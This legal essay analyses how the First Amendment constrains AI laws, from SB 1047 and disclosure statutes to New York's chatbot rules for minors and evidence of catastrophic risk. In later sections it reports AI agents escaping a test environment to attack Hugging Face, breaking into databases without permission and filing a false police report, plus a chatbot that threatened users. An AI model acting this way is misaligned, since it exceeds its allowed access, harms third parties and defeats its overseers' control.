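California's SB 1047, which legislators considered in 2024, would have required developers of the most capable models either to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons that could cause mass casualties, or to take precautions against them. Critics said this censored the models. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* disagreed, on much the same grounds as Salib. It argued that output is generally a tool rather than human expression, so the bill would face only intermediate scrutiny and would survive it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court ruled on it.

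The article also made a fallback argument in case judges found some expression in the output. Courts already apply intermediate scrutiny to things that are both expressive and functional, such as source code for evading copyright protection. They have also upheld limits on very dangerous speech, including speech that materially helps foreign terrorists.

The terrorism example, from *Holder*, offers only limited reassurance. Intermediate scrutiny was not enough in that case because the law applied to the plaintiffs on account of what they wanted to teach. Instructions for making a weapon are also dangerous because of what they communicate, so if users have a full right to receive them, intermediate scrutiny would not be enough for a law restricting them either. The government still won *Holder*, and a mass-casualty weapon is much closer to terrorism than to a violent video game. But a state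 legislature could not count on the deference that Roberts gave the federal government.

The puzzle about machine speech doesn't arise when a person publishes what the machine made. In 2025 Montana passed a law regulating deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or audio faked or altered, usually with AI. A political committee called Accountability in State Government sent out flyers with photographs of candidates to which it had added pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three of the candidates complained, and the state's Commissioner of Political Practices opened an investigation. The committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel, sued in May 2026.

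On September 16 a federal judge stopped the state from enforcing the law against them while the case continues, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. The commissioner had said he would dismiss the complaints, but the judge held that this did not end the dispute. The law restricted speech based on its content and viewpoint, so strict scrutiny applied. The judge accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest, but the state lost, as in the Louisiana social media case, because the law was not narrowly tailored to that interest. The ruling did not depend on how well the state could prove that deepfakes mislead voters.

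The order protects only the committee and Bartel, because the Supreme Court has told trial judges to limit such relief to the people who sued. Montana can still enforce the law against others.

### Limits on releasing model weights

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back. A law against releasing a dangerous model's weights might look like censorship of software, and its opponents usually cite *Bernstein v. Department of State*. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export such software. A federal trial judge agreed with him that source code is speech.

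Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, because people write algorithms and use them to explain ideas to each other, whereas a training run produces the weights. In *Bernstein*, the appeals court sided with Bernstein on source code but expressed no view on object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. Mark and Scher therefore go too far when they say the court rejected the idea that object code is speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the opinion isn't binding, as they point out.

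Lawfare's article argues more fully that a model's weights carry no message from one person to another, because no human writes them and no human can read them. Being unreadable proves little by itself, since nobody can read the data on a DVD either, and the film on it is still speech. But the DVD encodes a message that the film's author chose, while a model's weights can generate countless answers that nobody planned. The dispute over weights is therefore largely the same as the dispute over output, and someone who thinks chatbot answers are the developer's speech has reason to protect the weights that produce them.

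Even then, the state's reason for the restriction matters. If a legislature restricts weights because the model can help people make weapons, it is regulating what the weights do. The article compares this to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. Intermediate scrutiny seems right for such a law, and it would let a state rely on reasonable inferences about what a model can do, as Congress did about TikTok. A legislature that restricted weights because it disliked the political opinions in the model's output could not justify the law this way.

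### Approval before release

Mark and Scher also consider a licensing system under which the government would have to approve a model before a developer trained it, released its weights or sold access to it. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to restrain the development of advanced AI. The paper's examples are aircraft certification, drug approval and nuclear licensing. A drug is not speech, but if a model's output is, the licence becomes a prior restraint, meaning that the government can block speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.

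Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow this if the procedure had enough safeguards. The Supreme Court listed the safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor had to decide quickly, a court had to be able to review the decision promptly, and the censor had to prove that the film was unprotected. If those rules carried over to AI, the government would have to justify refusing one particular model, which experts can test, rather than prove that a whole medium does harm, as California had to.

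A quick decision would be harder to guarantee, because a careful safety review might take months. Mark and Scher expect slow administrative procedure to be the largest obstacle to licensing. They also think Congress would need to pass a new law letting an agency issue licences. A rule that only required developers to test their models, and gave the government no veto, would avoid most of these problems.

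Their other proposal is for the government to classify dangerous AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear research. Classification would face a harder test than California's law did. Mark and Scher call it a "classic" prior restraint, which a court presumes unconstitutional unless publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In 1979 a federal judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. AI researchers would presumably reply that a paper on training methods is much further from causing a disaster than the design of a bomb is.

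### Required disclosures

A law that makes a company publish something dictates the content of its speech, so courts start from strict scrutiny. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes two tests for commercial speech, such as advertising, that are easier for the government to meet. Under the *Central Hudson* test, a form of intermediate scrutiny, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The *Zauderer* test, which is easier still, allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements that are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

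Companies now have good reason to argue that the facts are controversial. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres, because they concerned abortion. The Ninth Circuit still used *Zauderer*'s easy test in 2019 to uphold a local warning about mobile phone radiation. But courts have since struck down cancer warnings for glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. A state that required AI companies to warn of a catastrophe would have the same problem, because some qualified experts doubt the danger.

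California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose plainer facts about their training data. They must post a summary that covers the data's sources and approximate size, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether any of it is synthetic. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, Elon Musk's xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and asked for an injunction.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request on March 4, 2026. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models. xAI had argued that the law's real aim was to root out bias in AI, but Bernal found that this idea came from a supporter's testimony, not from the text of the law. xAI also claimed that exemptions for security and defence systems made the law content-based, an argument that LawAI, the institute where Sokhansanj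 and Arnold work, considered weak.

Still, Bernal applied the *Central Hudson* test, which is harder for California to meet than *Zauderer*. He was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* only in cases about misleading advertising. He found it too early to say whether the law demanded more than necessary, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

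On appeal, California argued that the law covers "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the brief). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually argues for more protection of speech, filed an amicus brief in favour of transparency, as Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes. xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on November 18 to reverse Bernal, and the court had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

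A climate case from the same court is a useful guide to how the judges might think. Newsom signed two climate disclosure laws in 2023, the first of their kind in any state (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). SB 253 requires large companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to report the financial risks they face from climate change. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, on November 9, 2026, a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, but blocked the rest.

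The panel treated reports of a company's own emissions as commercial speech because they state facts about its operations and matter to investors, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). It applied intermediate scrutiny and credited studies in which mandatory reporting had cut emissions by 7 to 8 per cent. Emissions from suppliers and customers were too remote from the company's own business for reports of them to count as commercial speech, so the state had to satisfy strict scrutiny. It failed, partly because it had no relevant evidence that this reporting would reduce emissions.

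The risk reports failed because the judges saw them as value-laden opinions on a political controversy rather than economic facts, and this reason matters more for AI. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to say how climate change should affect their plans. California also had milder options, such as encouraging voluntary reports.

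*Sanchez* should help California against xAI, because a summary of training data consists of facts about the developer's own product. But the ruling is preliminary, and the full court or the Supreme Court may still review it.

### The frontier-model laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

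California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and disclose how they have assessed and reduced such risks. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

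New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers reports that the RAISE Act covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report an incident within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. From 2028, SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that no other state had required this.

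To defend any of these laws under intermediate scrutiny, a state has to show that the reports serve its interest in finding out what the companies are doing and what has gone wrong. It does not have to prove that AI will cause a catastrophe, just as California did not have to prove in *Sanchez* how much damage climate change would do. California did need some evidence, however, and the panel rejected its claim that the reports would prevent misleading advertising because the record did not show that companies that talked about climate change routinely misled people.

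Some parts of the three AI laws are safer from legal challenge than others. In June 2026, Sokhansanj and Arnold treated AB 2013 as the early test case and expected the result to affect laws like SB 53 and RAISE. If courts follow *Sanchez*, incident reports should be the easiest part to defend, since they describe past events in the company's own operations. Frameworks should also be fairly safe as long as companies are reporting their own policies. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they handled hate speech and misinformation, but it suggested that a state could make them publish their existing policies.

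Risk assessments are more open to challenge. A developer that estimates the chance of a catastrophe is predicting an uncertain future, and the judges objected to that kind of prediction in the climate risk reports. California could answer that a developer can test whether its own model gives useful advice on making a weapon, whereas no company can test what Congress will do about the climate. That difference is real, but it helps California more with test results than with an overall forecast. If a court applied strict scrutiny to the forecasts, California would again have to prove a disputed danger. A legislature could reduce this legal risk by asking companies only for their tests and results, and leaving readers to draw their own conclusions. *Sanchez* binds only courts in the Ninth Circuit, so judges in New York and Illinois may take another view.

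The reports could also supply some of the evidence that a stricter law would need. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": legislators who act early may entrench bad rules, and those who wait may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose more about the risks while the government checks their claims. Some of the dangers are already on record, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained access to outside databases without permission. A log of such incidents would support the claim of an "actual problem" much better than the studies in *Brown*, which measured aggression with word puzzles and noise blasts.

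The companies still control much of this evidence. SB 53 lets them design their own risk management, and a developer that runs few tests will have few bad results to disclose. Illinois will require outside auditors, who can notice what a company failed to test. Disclosure laws would also ease the problem Batchelder raised in the Ohio case, that companies hold the data researchers need.

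## Chatbots and children: the closest parallel to Brown

A companion chatbot is an AI system that talks with its user as a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character, sometimes for months. Several states now restrict what these chatbots may say to minors, and these are the AI laws most like California's ban on violent games. In both cases, legislators wanted to protect children from a new interactive medium, and the research they could cite was mostly correlational. But parents have now sued chatbot companies over the deaths of their children, whereas the judges in *Brown* had no particular child to consider.

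### What the states forbid

New York has gone further than most. On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bars companies from offering under-18s any of twelve "unsafe AI companion features" (New York State Senate, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors*, 2026). A chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is human or has feelings, imply that the two have a personal relationship, present opinions as its own, flatter the child, or use personal information that the child gave it in an earlier session. The law also bars sexually explicit material, encouragement to keep the conversations secret, and output that promotes suicide, self-harm or drug abuse. From January 1, 2027, the state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

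The law covers not only companion chatbots but any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in ordinary language, with narrow exceptions such as a customer-service chatbot that cannot discuss anything else. Read literally, it could prohibit a homework chatbot from gushing over a 15-year-old's essay, or from remembering that the child was nervous about last week's test. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum wondered in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Alito similarly objected that California's definition of a violent game was too vague.

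New York's law also makes no exception for parents who approve. It therefore avoids one fault Scalia found in California's law, which he mocked for letting any relative give a child a supposedly dangerous game. But the lack of an exception worsens another fault he found, excessive breadth, because a parent who thinks a friendly chatbot would help a shy 16-year-old cannot consent to one.

California has mostly regulated how companies manage the risk. Its SB 243, passed in 2025, requires companion chatbots to remind minors periodically to take a break and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed a law requiring developers to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. The same package limits chatbot sessions, according to CalMatters' *California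 enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). In Congress, the proposed GUARD Act would bar minors from using human-like companion chatbots.

State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). Judges have said little about them so far. Two days after Hochul signed the New York law, Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) found no court decision under it.

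### Whether the bans restrict speech because of its content

Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, thinks most of these laws would fail. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that a ban on companion chatbots is content-based because legislators want to keep minors from messages they consider too intimate, manipulative or persuasive. Teenagers also use these chatbots for role-play, religious discussion and emotional support, and he denies that a state may suppress all of that because some conversations go badly. Much of *Brown* supports him. Scalia held that interactive media get full protection and refused to create a category of speech that is unprotected only for children. Barthold reads *Paxton* as an exception for sexual material that does not extend to chatbots.

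He also adds the fear of chatbots to Scalia's list of past alarms about dime novels, films and comic books, and expects that fear to look overblown in time. This is the weaker part of his case because the list includes only alarms that faded, so it doesn't show how often such alarms turn out to be right.

In *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026), Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, defends the states. He points out that a bookshop does not encourage a child to fall in love with it and hide the relationship from his parents. He sees a chatbot as a service like an interactive search engine, because it responds to one user's prompts, and thinks it has a much weaker claim to First Amendment protection than a social network where people debate politics. He relies on Justice Kagan's remark in *Moody* that the Court was not dealing with feeds that respond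 solely to how users act online. He also takes from *Paxton* the principle that a state with power over a subject may use the ordinary means of exercising it. He compares chatbots to a swimming pool, which a homeowner may have to fence because children will be drawn to it.

Thayer is right that *Brown* did not involve anything that could adapt its words to a particular child. But a private letter also has only one reader, and it is still speech. Kagan left the question about feeds open and did not decide it in the states' favor. Thayer also quotes at length from Thomas's opinion in *Brown* on parental authority without mentioning that it was a solo dissent.

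He got some support in August 2026, when Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law on personalised social media feeds for minors. Davila reasoned that such a feed is a "mirror" of the user's interests and not speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). The comparison to a mirror is less convincing for a chatbot, because a chatbot composes new sentences, while a feed arranges existing posts.

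The two lawyers partly agree about New York's law. Thayer advises legislators to avoid content-based restrictions and instead require accounts, age checks, parental oversight and published safety information for all chatbots, so that courts apply intermediate scrutiny. Most of the twelve features in New York's law depend on what the chatbot communicates. The restriction on reusing personal information is arguably a rule about design, but a ban on expressing opinions is hard to describe that way. If a chatbot's output is protected speech, much of the law would probably face strict scrutiny even on Thayer's account.

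### One death and a general law

The first prominent ruling on that question came in a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III. He began using Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to chatbots playing characters, in April 2023. He talked with characters from *Game of Thrones* and with chatbots that posed as licensed therapists. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted, withdrew to his room and did worse at school. He died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. A chatbot playing a queen had urged him to come home to her, and he told it that he could soon before he died.

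Garcia sued for wrongful death and negligence, among other claims. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that a ruling for Garcia would violate its users' First Amendment rights. Conway refused in May 2025, writing that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". She drew on Barrett's doubt in *Moody* about whether a company expresses anything when it leaves decisions to an AI system. The case was still at an early stage, and she did not rule that the output is unprotected. It later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning and no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death.

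Other families have made similar claims. Cynthia Montoya of Colorado sued Character.AI over the death of her daughter Juliana, who started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year (McQue, 2026, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*). States have begun to sue as well. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight coordinated suits that state attorneys general announced in October 2026. According to ABC News, the suits accuse OpenAI of hurting children and deceiving adults, in breach of consumer protection laws.

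A suit like Garcia's is about one child. At trial, she would have had to show that the chatbot more likely than not caused her son's death, and jurors could have read the messages and weighed other explanations. A verdict for her would have made the company pay damages, which can still burden speech, so Conway had to consider the First Amendment. A legislature, by contrast, has to justify a rule for millions of children whose conversations nobody has examined.

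A family could win a lawsuit over a chatbot even if the evidence would not support a law, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a chatbot drives one child in a million to suicide and comforts thousands of others. That child's family might win its case, although a study of the average child would find that the chatbot does good. Suppose instead that 20 in every million non-users die by suicide each year, compared with 30 in every million users, and that chatbots cause the whole difference. A legislature would have a strong reason to act, but no family could win on the statistics alone, because chatbots would be responsible for only 10 of the 30 deaths among users.

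Barthold also points out that many people use chatbots and some people die by suicide, so some users will die by suicide even if chatbots are harmless. Thayer cites a survey in which 64 per cent of young people used them. If chatbots had no effect, we would expect about 64 per cent of the young people who die by suicide to have used them. Counting such deaths therefore shows very little about whether chatbots cause suicide. The transcripts are better evidence, because they record whether a chatbot encouraged a child or told the child to get help.

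### Causation and size

If a survey found that teenagers who treat a chatbot as a friend are lonelier than those who do not, a state might cite it as evidence of harm. But like the surveys in *Brown*, it would not show whether the chatbot made them lonely. Lonely teenagers have more reason to look for a friend in a chatbot, so researchers would have to question the same teenagers again later to find out whether the loneliness or the chatbot friendship came first.

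Huang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice and found that mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but not the reverse. This fits the idea that troubled children turn to AI. However, the study covered AI use in general, and the pattern may differ for companion chatbots.

An experiment could separate cause from effect. Fang and colleagues (2025), at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, had 981 adults use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to a type of conversation. Those who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, so this result is correlational and doesn't supply the causal proof that California lacked in Brown. The experiment also had no group that went without a chatbot.

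Other experimental results favour the companies. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to an AI companion relieved adults' loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. Relief after a short chat doesn't predict the effects of a year of use, any more than a loud noise after a video game predicts a year of fights. But the study still gives little help to a state that has to prove harm.

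New York would be in a weaker position on causation than California was in 2011. California at least had many experiments that supported its case, and some longitudinal studies. New York's advantage is that the harm it wants to prevent, a child's suicide, is much graver than the effects Scalia dismissed as minuscule, which were measured with noise blasts and word puzzles.

Suicide is too rare for most studies to detect a change in its rate. With the invented rates above, researchers who followed 100,000 users and 100,000 non-users for a year would expect three deaths in one group and two in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. They would need to follow millions of children to detect such a difference reliably. This clearly illustrates Alito's worry that a state may be unable to get the evidence the majority demanded. The same difficulty gives courts good reason to take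 individual transcripts seriously, though transcripts cannot show how common such conversations are.

### Other media and milder remedies

Scalia would also ask why New York singled out chatbots. Its law does not cover a video game character scripted to declare love for the player, or an influencer who flatters teenage followers. The De Freitas study compares media, but its results don't help the state, because companions relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did. New York's best answer is that a scripted character cannot read a child's message about suicide and reply by encouraging it. A judge can see this real difference in a transcript, without a meta-analysis. It justifies treating chatbots differently on suicide, but it does not justify barring them from complimenting children while games remain free to do so.

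Under *Playboy*, the state must also prove that plausible milder remedies would fail. Barthold proposes controls that parents can adjust to the child's age and maturity, and Ambrose also prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards to bans. Relying on parents has limits, since Setzer's parents took his phone away on his therapist's advice and he found it. But confiscating a phone is cruder than a setting that limits or reports on a chatbot, so this one failure is weak evidence of how well such settings would work. A state could test them by having people pose as 13-year-olds, as the FTC did with video games.

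The age checks also burden adults. Companies may not offer the twelve features to anyone until they have checked that the person is an adult, so a 40-year-old who wants a chatbot with opinions must first prove his age. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objects that this makes all users pass an age check. California's ban on violent games burdened adults much less, since at most they had to show identification in a shop. New York requires companies to offer a method that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company, which reduces the burden but does not remove it.

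Judges who take the danger seriously may still feel bound to rule against a state. In December 2025 a federal trial judge blocked a Texas law requiring age checks and parental consent in app stores. Fox Rothschild's *Texas Federal Court Enjoins Texas App Store Accountability Act* (2025) recounts that he acknowledged suicides that had followed chatbot conversations. He nevertheless held that the First Amendment prevailed, however compelling the policy concerns. In July 2026 the Supreme Court issued an unexplained order letting Texas enforce the law, so other judges cannot be sure how much of the trial judge's reasoning survives.

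New York's rule on suicide has the best chance of surviving strict scrutiny. Barthold himself is "completely open" to the idea that a state could justify forbidding chatbots to persuade minors to kill themselves. He thinks a required referral to a crisis line might pass too, as long as the chatbot is allowed to keep talking, since cutting off a desperate person could make things worse. The ban on flattery has much less support. New York's legislators may well need the clause they included to let the rest of the law stand if a court strikes down one part.

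## How evidence of catastrophic AI risk would fare

When a chatbot encourages a child's suicide, a judge can read the transcript. There is no comparable record of an AI catastrophe, such as a pandemic that someone started with a model's help or a system that escaped its developers' control and killed many people. A state that wants to prevent the first such catastrophe has to rely on tests, smaller incidents and forecasts.

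*Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and the First Amendment* (Kogan 2025) argues that regulators can do little about the risk of AI catastrophe, because the First Amendment protects AI output in many important cases and the risk is too speculative to justify restricting it. Hundreds of public figures signed a statement in May 2023 warning that AI might cause human extinction, and regulators have paid growing attention to the danger. Kogan welcomes the constitutional limit because it keeps legislators from holding back useful technology. Salib denies that AI output is anyone's protected speech, and if he is right, much of Kogan's argument fails.

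The opposite view is that governments have to act on informed predictions, because nobody can test a harm on this scale by letting it happen. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) imagines scientists telling a government agency that a new technology could do enormous harm, though they can't say how likely that is. He thinks it would be absurd for the agency to wait for a precise figure. Governments already act on rough estimates about climate change and pandemics. For dangers like these, he recommends a "maximin" strategy, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

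Mark and Scher add that governments usually learn from disasters. The United States created its aviation regulator after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Mark and Scher doubt that anyone could recover in the same way from a disaster caused by a system more intelligent than people.

### The call for "evidence-based" policy

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, saying that AI rules should be rooted in science and fact. Several members of Congress had told him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. That same year, seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, argued that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers commit themselves heavily.

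Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also neglect harms that are hard to measure, and a disaster may come without smaller ones before it. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Even if every flight had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, there would have been a 39 per cent chance of nine successes in a row.

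Casper and colleagues also warn that industries demand proof in order to delay regulation. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Their other examples are acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change. All of these dangers turned out to be real, so the list is as one-sided as Scalia's list of alarms that faded.

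Casper and colleagues' distinction between substantive and process rules is more useful. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, while process rules govern how they do it, for example by making them register models or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those rules produce evidence. Courts draw a roughly similar line when they apply less demanding tests to laws that require the disclosure of facts than to bans on speech.

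Tokson and Casper's team mainly advise legislators, whereas Kogan asks what the Constitution allows, so both sides could be right. A legislature might be wise to act on a prediction and still lose in court because it chose to restrict speech.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what people could do in a laboratory with an AI model's help, whereas most tests of what models know about biology consist of written questions. In the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters, and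 the other 76 to use the internet alone.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. A lawyer for the AI industry would certainly quote that result, but so few people finished that the trial gives little information about the size of any effect. The margin of error runs from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. The team would have needed roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling.

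The partial results, however, favored the AI group, which did better at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also estimated, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, though the margin of error included no effect. Scalia would probably have called this ambiguous proof.

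The models tested are also out of date. The trial ended in August 2025, and the results appeared six months later. Hong's team attributed part of the AI group's difficulty to the models, which often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended wrong materials. A more accurate model would remove that obstacle but might help less with manual skill, which participants still needed to practice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The trial therefore cannot show that today's models are safe, and it gives no direct evidence that they are dangerous. Someone would have to repeat it with current models, and developers may well release another generation before those results are out.

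The trial also covered only one kind of attacker, beginners who worked alone. A trained biologist might get much more help from the same model, or might not need it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An AI agent is a system that carries out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

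The California Attorney General also alleges that hundreds of agents coordinated their actions, and that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources.

Four nonprofit groups list several other incidents in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database without permission, and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

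This evidence is much closer to an "actual problem" than anything California had in *Brown*. The attack happened and had a victim, so a state would not need a correlation to prove it. The attack also shows that a leading company can fail to notice what its own systems are doing. But breaking into a computer is far from killing a million people, and a state that infers a risk of the second from the first is making a prediction.

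The state and the nonprofits also interpret the attack differently. California's attorney general calls it entirely foreseeable, blames OpenAI for testing dangerous models in a flawed environment, and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. That account helps California hold the company responsible. But if better precautions would have prevented the attack, the attack is weaker evidence that nobody can control advanced AI. The nonprofits argue that no reliable method of control exists, and one incident cannot settle whether they or the state are right.

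### Forecasts and admissions

Tokson cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction, or something equivalent, at 10 per cent or higher. He accepts that this figure is a best guess and not a calculation from historical or experimental data. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues quote, think such estimates are meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate them.

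Measuring how fast AI improves does not supply that data. A forecaster could predict every test score correctly and still be wrong about whether anyone will use a model to make a weapon, or whether the safeguards will work. Researchers can check a forecast of a test score within months, but they have no series of AI catastrophes to check a forecast of harm against.

*Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that forecasts more than about five years ahead are almost useless for policy. It adds that humans have never gone extinct, so any estimate of the risk should start from zero. The extinction argument is weak, because anyone able to check the record must have survived, however high the risk was. The objection to long-range forecasts is stronger, but it supports inaction less than the essay implies, because an inaccurate forecast can be too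 low as well as too high.

Tokson thinks experts can estimate the risk by dividing it into steps. They can ask how likely developers are to build AI that exceeds human abilities, how likely that AI is to pursue goals that conflict with ours, and how likely that conflict is to end in extinction. Each step has partial precedents, including an AI system that deleted data it was supposed to sort, and the many species that humans have wiped out.

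Multiplying the chances turns small disagreements about each one into a large disagreement about the total risk. Suppose one expert puts the three chances at 50, 40 and 10 per cent, which gives a total risk of 2 per cent. An expert who halves each figure gets 0.25 per cent, and one who doubles each gets 16 per cent. The highest estimate is 64 times the lowest, and a judge has no obvious way to choose between them.

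The nonprofits rely heavily on what the companies' own leaders have said. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. Elon Musk has said that AI could destroy civilisation. In November 2026 Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident might do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. The most damaging testimony in *Brown* came from the state's main expert, but here it comes from the industry, which cannot easily dismiss as fantasy a danger its own leaders describe.

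Still, Amodei's figure is a personal estimate, and "really, really badly" could cover many outcomes short of extinction. Companies also list risks for investors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. These statements show that informed people take the danger seriously, but not how great it is.

### What carries over from the research on games

The two bodies of evidence have almost opposite weaknesses.

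| | Violent video games | Catastrophic AI harm |
|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | Slightly more aggression in many children | Mass deaths or permanent loss of control |
| Direct research | Many experiments and longitudinal studies | A few trials of what models help people do |
| Main doubt | Whether a small correlation reflects a real effect | How likely the harm is |
| What more studies could do | Narrow the estimate of the effect | Measure abilities and safeguards, but not the rate of catastrophes |
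| Cost of waiting for proof | Some extra aggression, if the effect is real | Possibly a disaster that nobody can undo |

Scalia's complaint about word puzzles also applies to virology exams, because a high score is a stand-in for the harm that matters. Hong and colleagues found a gap between models' knowledge and what people can do with their help. A state should expect judges to discount exam scores and give more weight to laboratory trials and real incidents.

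Scalia's question about cartoons also applies to AI. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that new AI rules should wait until we understand how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. Hong's trial addresses this question directly, because the comparison group could use the internet. If a new trial found that novices were far more successful with a current model than with the internet, a state would have the kind of comparison that California lacked in *Brown*.

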